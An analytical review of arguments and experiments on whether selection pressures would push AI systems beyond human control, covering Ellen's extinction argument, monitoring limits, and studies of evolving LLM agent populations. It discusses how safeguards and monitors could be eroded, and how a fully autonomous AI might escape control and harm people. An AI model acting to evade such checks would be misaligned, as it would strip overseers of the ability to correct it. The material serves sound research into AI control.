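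He thinks this makes matters worse. Rats evolved immune systems because rats that resisted infection left more offspring. Safeguards added by people would protect people while somewhat hindering the machine's own growth, so selection would tend to remove the safeguards. Ellen compares them to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

This is one of his better arguments, but it works only if a variant without the safeguard could still be copied. Suppose the chip factories accept only designs that include the safeguard. A variant that dropped it could then not be copied, however efficient it was. The safeguard would last as long as the factories kept checking for it, so the problem becomes keeping the checker from changing.

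A commenter proposed doing this with a core program, protected by redundant copies, that would keep its goals permanently while learning new facts and would run everything else as tools. Ellen argues that any controller would have to keep learning to predict a changing system and maintain its own hardware. It would then be another fully autonomous AI that needed a controller, and so on without end.

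That conclusion needs a further premise. To learn, a system has to change only some of its stored information. A navigation program can receive new maps every week without changing its instruction to find the shortest route. Ellen would need to show that a core with fixed goals couldn't adapt to changes in the world, or that selection could affect the goals despite the redundant copies. His claim that fixed instructions can come to have different effects is more convincing. An instruction to avoid harming people works only as well as the system's current model of what harms them.

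### Whether correction would keep up

*The Control Problem* describes control as a five-step loop in which the system detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its values and acts to correct any difference. Each step misses something, and Ellen says the losses multiply. If each step correctly handled 90% of the relevant effects, all five would succeed for about 59% of them (0.9⁵).

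But the loop runs repeatedly. If every pass had an independent 59% chance of catching a harmful effect, ten passes would miss only about 1 in 7,500 harmful effects. Repetition helps much less if the misses have a common cause. If the system has no sensor for a pollutant, every pass will miss it. The argument therefore depends on blind spots persisting and on selection favoring behavior whose harms fall within them.

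Ellen gives two reasons to expect lasting blind spots. Monitoring all the effects of one piece of code takes several others, which have effects of their own, so complete monitoring is impossible. Inspection also takes time, during which an effect may spread beyond the point where the system can correct it. He adds that the system couldn't pause while it inspected itself, because the inspector would be part of the system.

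Complete monitoring is impossible, but it may not be necessary. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's nine-step summary of the argument, written with Ellen's help, uses two examples from physics to address this question. An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas tank without following any molecule, because the movements average out. But when three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow until the prediction fails. Petillo suggests asking which example the world resembles more.

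Control doesn't always require prediction, though. An autopilot keeps a plane level without predicting gusts of wind, by correcting after each one. This works only if errors can be measured while they are still small and reversible.

The fifth of Petillo's nine steps holds that preserving an AI system's values would take more control than any system could have. Commenters on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* agreed that the argument depends on this step. One objected that small errors needn't compound. People already run some complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within safe limits, and a more intelligent operator should do better. Ellen agreed that backups work well in aircraft, but said this was because aircraft software isn't constantly changing. Another reply used the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two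 earlier crashes had led to more scrutiny, to argue that controls fail in the places where nobody thought to look.

The Boeing example shows that careful organisations still have accidents, but investigators can find the cause and change the procedure, so it doesn't follow that accidents must accumulate until the whole system fails. Petillo's own reply is more relevant. People who damage the environment eventually suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop. A fully autonomous AI could poison the air without harming itself, so it would lack that reason.

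Another commenter suggested that an AI system that cared about people would shut itself down if it found that it was bound to drift. The reply was that the system might have other goals by then. In a related proposal on Ellen's essay, the system would destroy itself on a schedule and leave people the means to build a fresh version. That would prevent inherited changes from accumulating, provided that the new version came from the original plans. It would also make the system depend on people again, so the system would no longer fit Ellen's definition.

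### Results from computer science

Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no program can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. It also shows that people can construct provably aligned models by combining a finite set of operations that have each been proved aligned.

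The theorem therefore limits someone who must judge arbitrary programs, but not someone who can choose which programs to build. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes a similar point about an earlier paper. It argues that if such results ruled out designing complex systems without unintended consequences, they would also undermine formal verification, an established field in which engineers prove that software meets its specification.

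Ellen can still answer that a proof about a model covers its outputs for given inputs, whereas he is concerned with what those outputs do in the world after passing through machines, weather and other people's decisions. No theorem guarantees that those effects are safe, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that they are uncontrollable either, because it is about programs, not the physical world.

### From selection to extinction

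For the argument to hold, selection would have to escape control and also favour something lethal. Ellen expects it to favour lethal changes because machines and people need different physical conditions. Factories need temperatures of more than 1,400°C to melt silicon, computers run best when very cold, and people need to stay close to room temperature throughout their lives. Hard machines can survive a much wider range of conditions than soft bodies. He concludes that most changes that would help the machines would kill people.

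Chip factories already reach those temperatures inside buildings while the people outside stay comfortable. Ellen anticipates this objection and replies that temperature is easy to measure and contain, but that the machines would need innumerable other conditions, most of which no control system could track. His reply makes the claim very hard to test, because nobody can say what those conditions are.

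Competition for resources is a simpler route to the same result. Energy and materials that go to people aren't available to the machines, and people would have no useful work to offer in return. For this reason, Ellen thinks Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI is roughly right, though he wants to describe it in terms of what hardware needs. A critic commenting on *The Control Problem* replied that machines don't have to stay on Earth and that some kind of symbiosis is also possible, as has happened before in evolution. Ellen dismisses the first possibility because he sees no reason a system built on Earth would stop using Earth's resources.

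Ellen's essay ends with the claim that because a controller removes the lethal effects it can correct, evolution selects for the lethal effects it can't. The first half is right, but the second doesn't follow. As with the hidden copies that survive a scan, escaping removal isn't enough for a variant to spread, and a harmless improvement that needs no correction also escapes removal. Ellen's conclusion requires harmful variants to be fitter than harmless ones, and his physical argument shows that they could be, but not that they generally would be.

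A simple model shows what else matters. Suppose a harmful variant leaves 10% more copies than its rivals in each round of replacement, and checks remove some share of its copies every round. Its numbers relative to its rivals then change by a factor of

(1 + 0.10) × (1 − share removed)

If the checks remove 20%, the factor is 0.88 and the variant dies out. If they remove 5%, it is 1.045 and the variant spreads. Correction can therefore be imperfect and still stop the variant from spreading.

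### The estimate of centuries

Ellen says that a fully autonomous AI would cause human extinction in "at most hundreds of years". He reasons that life took at least 3.4 billion years to produce a species that could kill people everywhere on Earth, but that artificial evolution would be much faster. The machines would inherit human abilities through training, their code would spread in milliseconds, and their hardware would reproduce in weeks. They would also change the world in larger steps, because present conditions on Earth suit them so poorly.

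These are reasons to expect "faster than 3.4 billion years", which leaves an enormous range. In the simple model, a variant growing by 4.5% a round would need about 314 rounds to become a million times as common relative to its rivals. That would take six years if rounds are weekly and three centuries if they are yearly, and it would never happen if the checks remove slightly more than 9% of copies. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, because the system doesn't exist. Ellen says that the rate calculations are beyond him, and that Sandberg and Landry had planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions.

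He offers a trend rather than a calculation, saying that the energy used by technology has grown exponentially for about a thousand years and that, if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Reaching that temperature, 327°C, would take very roughly 100,000 times the energy that people use today. To get there within 400 years, energy use would have to grow by almost 3% a year. At 1% a year, it would take more than 1,100 years. The forecast has nothing to do with selection, because it would apply equally to a civilisation run entirely by humans. It is mainly a reason to think that such growth on Earth must stop.

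One commenter found the essay otherwise clear and persuasive, but expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AI so good at preventing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. The same commenter thought that cultures that put reproduction above everything else would come to dominate human societies with today's technology within a few thousand generations. Ellen and the commenter agree that selection can override what people want, but they disagree about how well an intelligent system could resist it, and neither has a calculation that would settle the question.

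### Guarantees and certainties

*The Control Problem* distinguishes two claims about a fully autonomous AI. The weaker claim, uncontainability, is that nobody could ever soundly guarantee that the long-term risk of extinction stays below an acceptable level. The stronger claim, convergence, is that the chance of extinction approaches certainty the longer the system lasts. Both go well beyond the claim that learning and selection occur together and reinforce each other, which could be true of a system that remained under control indefinitely.

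Convergence happens only if the risk of disaster doesn't shrink too fast. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, it would add up to about 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99% over 50,000. If the system became better at preventing disaster and the risk halved every century, the total would never exceed 2%. Ellen's argument that complexity outgrows control is meant to show that the risk wouldn't fall this way, so convergence depends on the same unproved step as the rest of the argument.

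In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen compares permanent control of a learning machine to perpetual motion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a perpetual motion machine would have to run without any supply of energy, while a control system can draw on outside power for as long as the power lasts. No known law of physics limits control in a way that would make safety impossible. Living things have used outside energy to repair and copy their DNA for billions of years, but they have also evolved a great deal in that time, which is Ellen's point.

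Some supporters describe the matter as settled. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a layman's summary of Landry's work, presents any long-term external alignment as strictly impossible. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it. A reader of Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof of its fifth step and was told that readers would first have to spend a long time learning the shape of the argument. Ellen himself writes that other researchers need to try to verify the result.

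*The Control Problem* holds that even without that verification, uncontainability alone should be reason enough never to come close to building such a system. Someone who rejects convergence could still accept this, since nobody can currently offer a guarantee covering centuries of self-directed learning and manufacturing. The case for stopping then depends on how much risk people will accept, and on whether they can build useful AI that never becomes able to maintain and reproduce itself without them.

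## Can an environment change AI behaviour that nobody set as a goal?

Researchers can observe selection in populations of today's language models, although nobody can measure it in Ellen's hypothetical machine. Until recently, Hendrycks and his critics relied mainly on evidence from animals, firms and simulated programs when they argued about whether competition would give AI systems traits that no developer wanted. Pilgrim and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026 with a simulated market.

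### Two markets for arithmetic

In each round, all 20 agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All of them ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. They differed only in their system prompts, which began as variations on a two-sentence description of a service that answers arithmetic problems. Pilgrim and colleagues did ten runs of 25 rounds under each of three sets of rules.

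In the two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market.

To break even, an agent in the accuracy market had to be right four times in five, and an agent in the token market had to write no more than 100 tokens per answer. The first agents averaged about 310 tokens, which would bankrupt them in the fifth round.

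When an agent went bankrupt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation" and gave it to a new agent, which inherited nothing else. The third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and new agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. Prompts still varied and passed to successors, but nothing an agent did affected the chance that its prompt would be copied.

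| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Each market moved the trait it priced in the expected direction. Accuracy also fell sharply in the token market, although no rule there rewarded wrong answers. An agent writing 160 tokens still lost 60 units a round in that market, so agents were still under pressure to be brief when the runs ended.

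The agents inherited prompts written in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market include "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them that they were in a market, how it paid or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback and kept no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payments. In other studies, researchers fine-tune models, or let them rewrite their own prompts, to win customers. Here, no agent's prompt changed during its lifetime, and no gradient step changed the model. The population's average behaviour changed because some agents left and others replaced them, as with Alchian's firms.

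### Why accuracy fell with token use

Darwin wrote that white cats with blue eyes are generally deaf. Someone who bred only from white, blue-eyed cats would therefore produce deaf cats without selecting for deafness. Biologists call such features correlated traits, and they change together under selection because they share a cause.

Writing out partial results makes a language model's answers longer and also more accurate on hard arithmetic, because the model produces one token at a time and can use each written result in the next step. An agent told to stay silent has to do two five-digit multiplications and a subtraction in one go, and usually fails. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not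 create it.

The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, whom Pilgrim and colleagues cite for the idea, worked out in 1983 how selection on one trait moves another. For these two traits, their equation becomes

change in average accuracy = V × s₁ + C × s₂

where V is the heritable variance in accuracy and C is the heritable covariance between accuracy and token use. The selection gradients s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly an agent's success in being copied depends on accuracy and on token use, each with the other held constant. In the token market s₁ is zero, because wrong answers cost nothing. But s₂ is negative and C is positive, so accuracy falls.

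Suppose ten agents write 100-token answers and get 10% right, while ten others write 400-token answers and get 60% right. Average accuracy is 35%. If the first group leaves an average of 1.5 copies per agent because it uses fewer tokens, and the second leaves 0.5, the next population has 15 agents of the first kind and 5 of the second. Average accuracy falls to 22.5%, even though accuracy had no effect on which agents were copied.

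Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models do better at it when they write out their reasoning, so their experiment shows selection following a known correlation. They expect other correlations to be harder to foresee, and cite the finding that fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways.

Correlations can also disappear. With a calculator, the agents could have given short, correct answers, and charging for tokens might not have reduced their accuracy. So a side effect measured on one model may not occur in the same model with better tools.

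### Selection or the rewriter's habits

The average agent could also change because of how Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites prompts. If it tends to add a request to work carefully, accuracy will rise even when success has no effect on copying. The second term of the Price equation represents this effect. The neutral condition was designed to reveal it by removing and copying agents at random, so that only rewriting and chance can change the average.

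Accuracy rose there by 29 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117, up from 0.039). However, a test on only ten runs can easily miss a real trend, and token use also rose. They accept that the rewriter may favour longer, more careful prompts.

If so, the result from the token market is more convincing, because accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting would have pushed it up. The comparison is also fair, because about two agents a round were replaced in both conditions, so the prompts had been rewritten a similar amount.

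The accuracy market is harder to interpret. Its final accuracy was significantly higher than the neutral condition's, but some of the rise from 37% may have come from rewriting. Subtracting the neutral condition's rise would probably overcorrect for this, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round and so rewrote fewer prompts. Its final token use (443) did not differ significantly from the neutral condition's (383), so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute the increase in token use to selection.

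Chance alone can also produce order. In the neutral runs, which had no selection, the number of founding prompts with surviving descendants fell from 20 to 6.7. In the token market, eight of the ten final populations each descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Any other quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that simple copying, with no preference for any option, reproduced most of the collective patterns in a large population of real agents.

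The neutral condition doesn't show how the rewriter treats prompts that selection has already made terse. It might lengthen them or exaggerate them, for example by turning a request for brevity into an order to be silent. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) suggests that a rewriter may favour certain results even without selection. In the study, language models modified small programs in chains of hundreds of steps, and every valid change was accepted. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge like this.

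Language models may therefore also tend toward particular kinds of prompts when they rewrite them. Selection could bring a population of prompts close to one of these kinds, and the rewriting model could then move it the rest of the way. Starting a neutral run from the evolved "silent calculator" prompts would test this.

### Cooperation across generations of agents

An earlier experiment shows how important a baseline is. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. All the agents gain if they all give, but each does better individually by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice, so a donor could judge a recipient only by how the recipient and its earlier partners had treated others.

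After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow among those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined among those on GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

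Selection could explain these trends if generous agents prospered and passed on their strategies. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A bias in how the models write strategies would produce the same pattern, and Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule this out. A version of the experiment with randomly chosen survivors would have helped separate the two explanations.

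The agents also knew that their goal was to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half would survive. They could use this knowledge to plan a better strategy, so the experiment combines selection with deliberate planning. It is therefore a reasonable model of assistants that know what their users want, but weaker evidence that an environment can change behaviour by itself.

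*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raises a different objection, that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of limited length. A donor gains nothing by giving in the last round, so it has no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vallinder and Hughes had tried to prevent this reasoning by not telling the agents the number of rounds.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a later study, addresses part of the problem. Its agents harvested a shared, renewable resource without being told how their actions determined their payoffs. They still saw the outcomes and learned from more successful peers, so they could adapt deliberately, which Pilgrim and colleagues' agents could not.

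*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the rewriter's bias. It simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and an instruction to act either collectively or selfishly. Users tended to copy the setups of higher earners, and occasional mutations switched a model or an instruction at random. Without selection, these mutations would leave about half the users with collective agents in the long run. When agents played in groups of 64, the share fell to between 9% and 19%, depending on the game, and total welfare was close to the worst possible in one of the three games. In groups of four, the collective share was 56% in one game and 18% in another.

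Selection can also favour cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) simulated populations of 12 agents playing in pairs. Each population started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, so by chance alone each type would take over in a third of the runs. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, and cooperative agents won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style.

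Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the conflict with Willis and colleagues' results. The structure of the games may matter too. In a pair, an agent can punish a partner who cheats, but in an anonymous group of 64 it can't withhold cooperation from only the cheats.

### Whether this is breeding by another name

Pilgrim and colleagues were breeding their agents by Boudry's standard, because their program made every copy. They largely accept this, calling the design "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". So their result isn't evidence that AI systems are escaping human control or would thrive outside it.

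But the objection is about who controlled the copying, and accuracy collapsed anyway. Boudry and Friederich said that a trait spreads under a breeder only if the breeder likes it or fails to notice it. Nobody wanted wrong answers, but the token market had no mechanism for detecting them. The experiment fits their account of breeding quite well, and it also shows that breeding offers little protection when the breeder checks only cost.

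Training a model with a reward for short answers and no penalty for errors would probably ruin its arithmetic too, so the failure is not specific to markets. The experiment shows that an environment can produce this kind of side effect, but not that it does so more easily than a badly chosen stated objective.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes an experiment that involved less human choice. Hintze evolved very small language models that trained their own successors inside a sandbox. In one population, every model had the same computing budget, and the program drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. Nobody scored the models, yet the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. Accurate copying spread because inaccurate copies usually didn't work. People wrote the rules of the environment, but they didn't set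 this as a goal.

When Hintze instead chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, a defective model that barely trained its successors took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. As in the token market, selecting for low resource use destroyed something the selection rule didn't measure.

Traits can also decay when they are uncorrelated with anything under selection. Another of Hintze's lineages began with a model that could recall 100 facts, and selection depended only on whether copying was reliable and used few resources. After 300 steps, the model recalled 84 of them. Copying errors had damaged some of the facts, and selection did not restore them.

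In a real market, customers usually care about both price and accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charged for both tokens and errors, but their figures allow a rough estimate of when the more accurate agents would do better. At one unit per token, the average agent from the end of the accuracy market would cost 283 units more per answer than its counterpart from the token market, but would be wrong 84 percentage points less often. It would do better only if each wrong answer cost more than about 337 units. With the original fine of 500 units, customers would therefore have to catch about two-thirds of the errors. Anyone can catch arithmetic errors with a calculator, but errors in legal or medical advice are much harder to catch.

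## How learning and selection can strengthen each other

In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, selection worked without any learning. Commercial AI systems usually go through both learning and selection. Developers train a model, customers keep some versions and drop others, and developers then train again from the versions that lasted. Ellen's argument relied on this kind of feedback loop, but the effects of training and selection might simply add up, one might amplify the other, or one might cancel much of the other. Researchers can distinguish these cases with the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes during copying.

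### Deriving the Price equation

Imagine a population of several variants. Variant i makes up a share xᵢ of the population, has an amount zᵢ of some trait and leaves wᵢ copies. If the average number of copies is w̄, variant i will make up a share xᵢwᵢ / w̄ of the next generation. Suppose its copies differ from it by Δzᵢ on average. Then

new average z = Σ xᵢ (wᵢ / w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the variants. The old average was Σ xᵢzᵢ, and subtracting it leaves

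change in average z = Σ xᵢ (wᵢ / w̄ − 1) zᵢ + Σ xᵢ (wᵢ / w̄) Δzᵢ

The ratio wᵢ / w̄ is a variant's relative fitness, and its average over the population is exactly 1. That makes the first sum the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, so

change in average z = Cov(w / w̄, z) + E[(w / w̄) × Δz]

Harris derives the equation by the same steps. For AI systems, selection by the environment belongs in the covariance term, also called the selection term. The transmission term includes any change that training makes to the copies and that later copies inherit, with each variant weighted by its fitness.

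Suppose two equally common versions of a customer-service assistant resolve 20% and 60% of complaints, so the average z is 0.4. The weaker version leaves 1.0 copies and the stronger 1.5. The stronger version then makes up 60% of the next generation, and selection raises the average by 0.04, to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. If developers also train every copy to resolve 5 more of every 100 complaints, the average reaches 0.49. If they instead train the copies to pass more cases to human staff, and each copy resolves 5 fewer of every 100 complaints as a result, the average falls to 0.39, which is below where it started even though customers preferred the stronger version throughout.

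The same arithmetic applies when the trait is fitness itself. The selection term is then the variance of fitness divided by its average, which can't be negative, so average fitness never falls if copying is perfect. In the example, it would rise from 1.25 to 1.30. This is a version of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. It fails once copies differ from their parents, and average fitness need not rise in Harris's model of AI systems that design their own successors.

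### When the whole exceeds the sum

In the example, the effects of training and selection only added up because training came after copying and changed both versions equally. Now suppose training comes first and customers judge the trained versions. Let fitness be w = 0.75 + 1.25z, so the untrained versions would still have 1.0 and 1.5 copies, as before.

| Effect of training before selection | Trait values | Fitness | Added by selection |
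|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.000 and 1.500 | 0.040 |
| Raises both by 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.65 | 1.063 and 1.563 | 0.038 |
| Spreads them apart | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.875 and 1.625 | 0.090 |
| Brings them together | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1.125 and 1.375 | 0.010 |

Training alone spreads the versions apart but leaves their average at 0.4, so by this measure it adds nothing. Selection alone adds 0.04. Together they add 0.09, which is more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Under this straight-line rule, the selection term equals 1.25 times the variance of the trait, divided by average fitness, so anything that increases the variance strengthens selection. Training could increase the variance if the stronger version learned good habits from its practice cases while the weaker one learned bad habits.

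The equation assigns the whole 0.09 to the selection term, although more than half of it depended on training. A large selection term therefore doesn't show that training was unimportant.

The figure of 0.09 also assumes that the next generation inherits the effects of training, as it does when a model's trained parameters are copied. But animals don't pass on what they learn, and a company may start its next round of development from the untrained versions. The trait values then return to 0.2 and 0.6, but the two versions now have shares of 35% and 65%, so the average is 0.46. Learning has led selection to move the inherited trait by 0.06 instead of 0.04, even though the learning itself wasn't inherited.

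### A needle in a haystack

In 1896, James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn can steer the evolution of what they inherit, which biologists now call the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a simple simulation to show how large the effect could be.

"How Learning Can Guide Evolution" describes an imaginary organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections. The organism benefits only if all 20 are set correctly, and there are about a million (2²⁰) ways to set them. An organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so in a population that can't learn, selection doesn't favor organisms that are close to the correct settings.

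Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. A 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. If the correct network has all 20 connections, a 1 is right, a 0 is a mistake that no learning can fix, and a ? leaves the setting to learning. The learning is very crude. On each of 1,000 trials, the organism sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it hits on the correct network. Its fitness is

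1 + 19n / 1,000

where n is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one that succeeds at once has a fitness of almost 20. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each child mixes the genes of two parents. Children can inherit a question mark but never the switch setting that a parent found for it.

The formula turns an isolated peak into a slope. These are the average fitnesses it gives to organisms with no 0s:

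| Number of ? genes | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 19.9 |

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation, which had 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of all genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. About three organisms in the first generation would have no 0s, and Belew calculates that about two organisms would find the correct network. These organisms would then have far more children than the rest. According to Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the 0 allele has disappeared by about the 20th generation.

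Twenty generations amount to 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need. Hinton and Nowlan never solved the problem without learning. Learning reduces the number of organisms needed but not the number of guesses, because 20,000 organisms with up to 1,000 trials each can make as many as 20 million guesses. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the search as a new organism, and takes far fewer resources.

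Learning also helps a population keep a solution. If a perfect organism mates with an ordinary one, their children will probably have some wrong genes. A solution dies out, however often it appears, if a good organism has on average fewer than one equally good child. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that this average is below one without learning and above one with it.

In "How Learning Can Guide Evolution", Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem, and they say that the Baldwin effect matters little if evolution can already reach a solution through gradual improvements. The organism also has to recognise the correct network when it finds it, so something must already have given it a standard of success.

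In *How morphological development can guide evolution*, Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2017) found a similar effect in a more physical task. They evolved simulated soft robots, each made of 48 elastic cubes, and selected the ones that travelled furthest in ten seconds. In 30 trials, each robot's shape and control pattern stayed the same for life. In another 30, both changed steadily from one genetically specified state to another. Each of these robots therefore passed through a range of designs, though this wasn't learning, because the robots couldn't adjust to their surroundings.

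After 10,000 generations, 25 of the 30 trials with robots that changed during their lifetimes had found a fast rolling design, compared with 6 of the 30 with fixed robots. The successful robots barely needed to change any more, and they slowed down only slightly when the researchers froze them in their starting state. Their body shapes had become almost fixed from birth, but their control patterns had not. Kriegman and colleagues think the control patterns stayed changeable because the successful bodies worked well with many of them. So evolution doesn't necessarily make every useful lifetime change innate.

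### Goals that evolve

Hinton and Nowlan gave their organisms a goal, but Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived in a simulated world with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, walls they could bump into and carnivores that hunted them.

Each agent inherited two small neural networks. Its action network chose where to move, and learning could change this network's parameters. Its evaluation network gave a score to the agent's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The reward at each moment was the change in that score:

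reward = score now − score a moment ago

Learning made the last action more likely if the score rose and less likely if it fell. Nobody told the agents that plants were good. An agent whose evaluation network gave high scores near plants would learn to approach them and would probably live to reproduce. One whose network gave high scores near carnivores would learn to approach them and be eaten. Learning therefore raised the scores that each agent's own network gave, while selection determined which networks lasted.

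Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one. They reported no statistical tests and didn't describe many of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of population, with each trial lasting at most 2,000 steps.

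| Population | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 |
| Neither, moving at random | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Compared with populations of fixed networks, those with learning alone gained 109 steps and those with evolution alone lost 69. Populations with both gained 170 steps, rather than the roughly 40 expected if the two effects had added up. In this world, evolution helped only agents that could also learn. The true gap may be larger, because the 2,000-step limit cut off 479 of the trials with both processes, compared with 92 of those with evolution only.

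The result depends on settings that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose because the original did not give them. The design of the agents also mattered more than evolution did. When the researchers replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations survived for an average of 1,149 steps with learning alone, longer than the neural agents did with both learning and evolution.

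*Habitats* (2026) uses a similar division of labour with modern reinforcement learning. Each individual in its population pairs a reward function, written as a Python program, with a policy (a system that chooses actions) trained to score well on it. Only the reward functions evolve. A surviving pair keeps its trained policy unchanged, while each new reward function gets a new policy trained from scratch.

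### Two levels by design

Engineers can also combine the two processes on purpose. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind did this with agents that played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent takes thousands of actions in a game and learns only at the end whether it has won, so it gets very little information about which actions were good.

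The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own formula for turning these points into an internal reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's parameters to earn more of that reward. Meanwhile, a slower process acted on a population of 30 agents, replacing those that won too rarely with copies of better ones. The copies had altered reward formulas and training settings, such as the size of each learning step.

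Agents rewarded only for winning made no progress. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players. Agents with evolved rewards played far better than both. A pair of these agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and won only a quarter of their games.

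The agents had other advantages, including a new kind of memory and much faster reactions than people, so the evolved rewards don't explain the whole result. But they show how learning and selection can complement each other. Winning was the right criterion but gave too little information to train on, so the agents learned from internal rewards, which gave plenty. Those rewards could easily have been the wrong ones, and selection for winning corrected them.

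Unlike Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, a copied agent starts with everything its predecessor learned. *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) notes that engineers have used this kind of inheritance successfully in artificial systems, but that it becomes a disadvantage when the environment changes quickly. Copies then start with habits suited to conditions that no longer exist.

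*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to language models. On one benchmark, a population of 16 models reached higher accuracy than a population of 8 and explored about 1.8 times as many configurations. However, the comparison uses each population's best individual score, and 16 models have more chances than 8 of getting a high score by luck.

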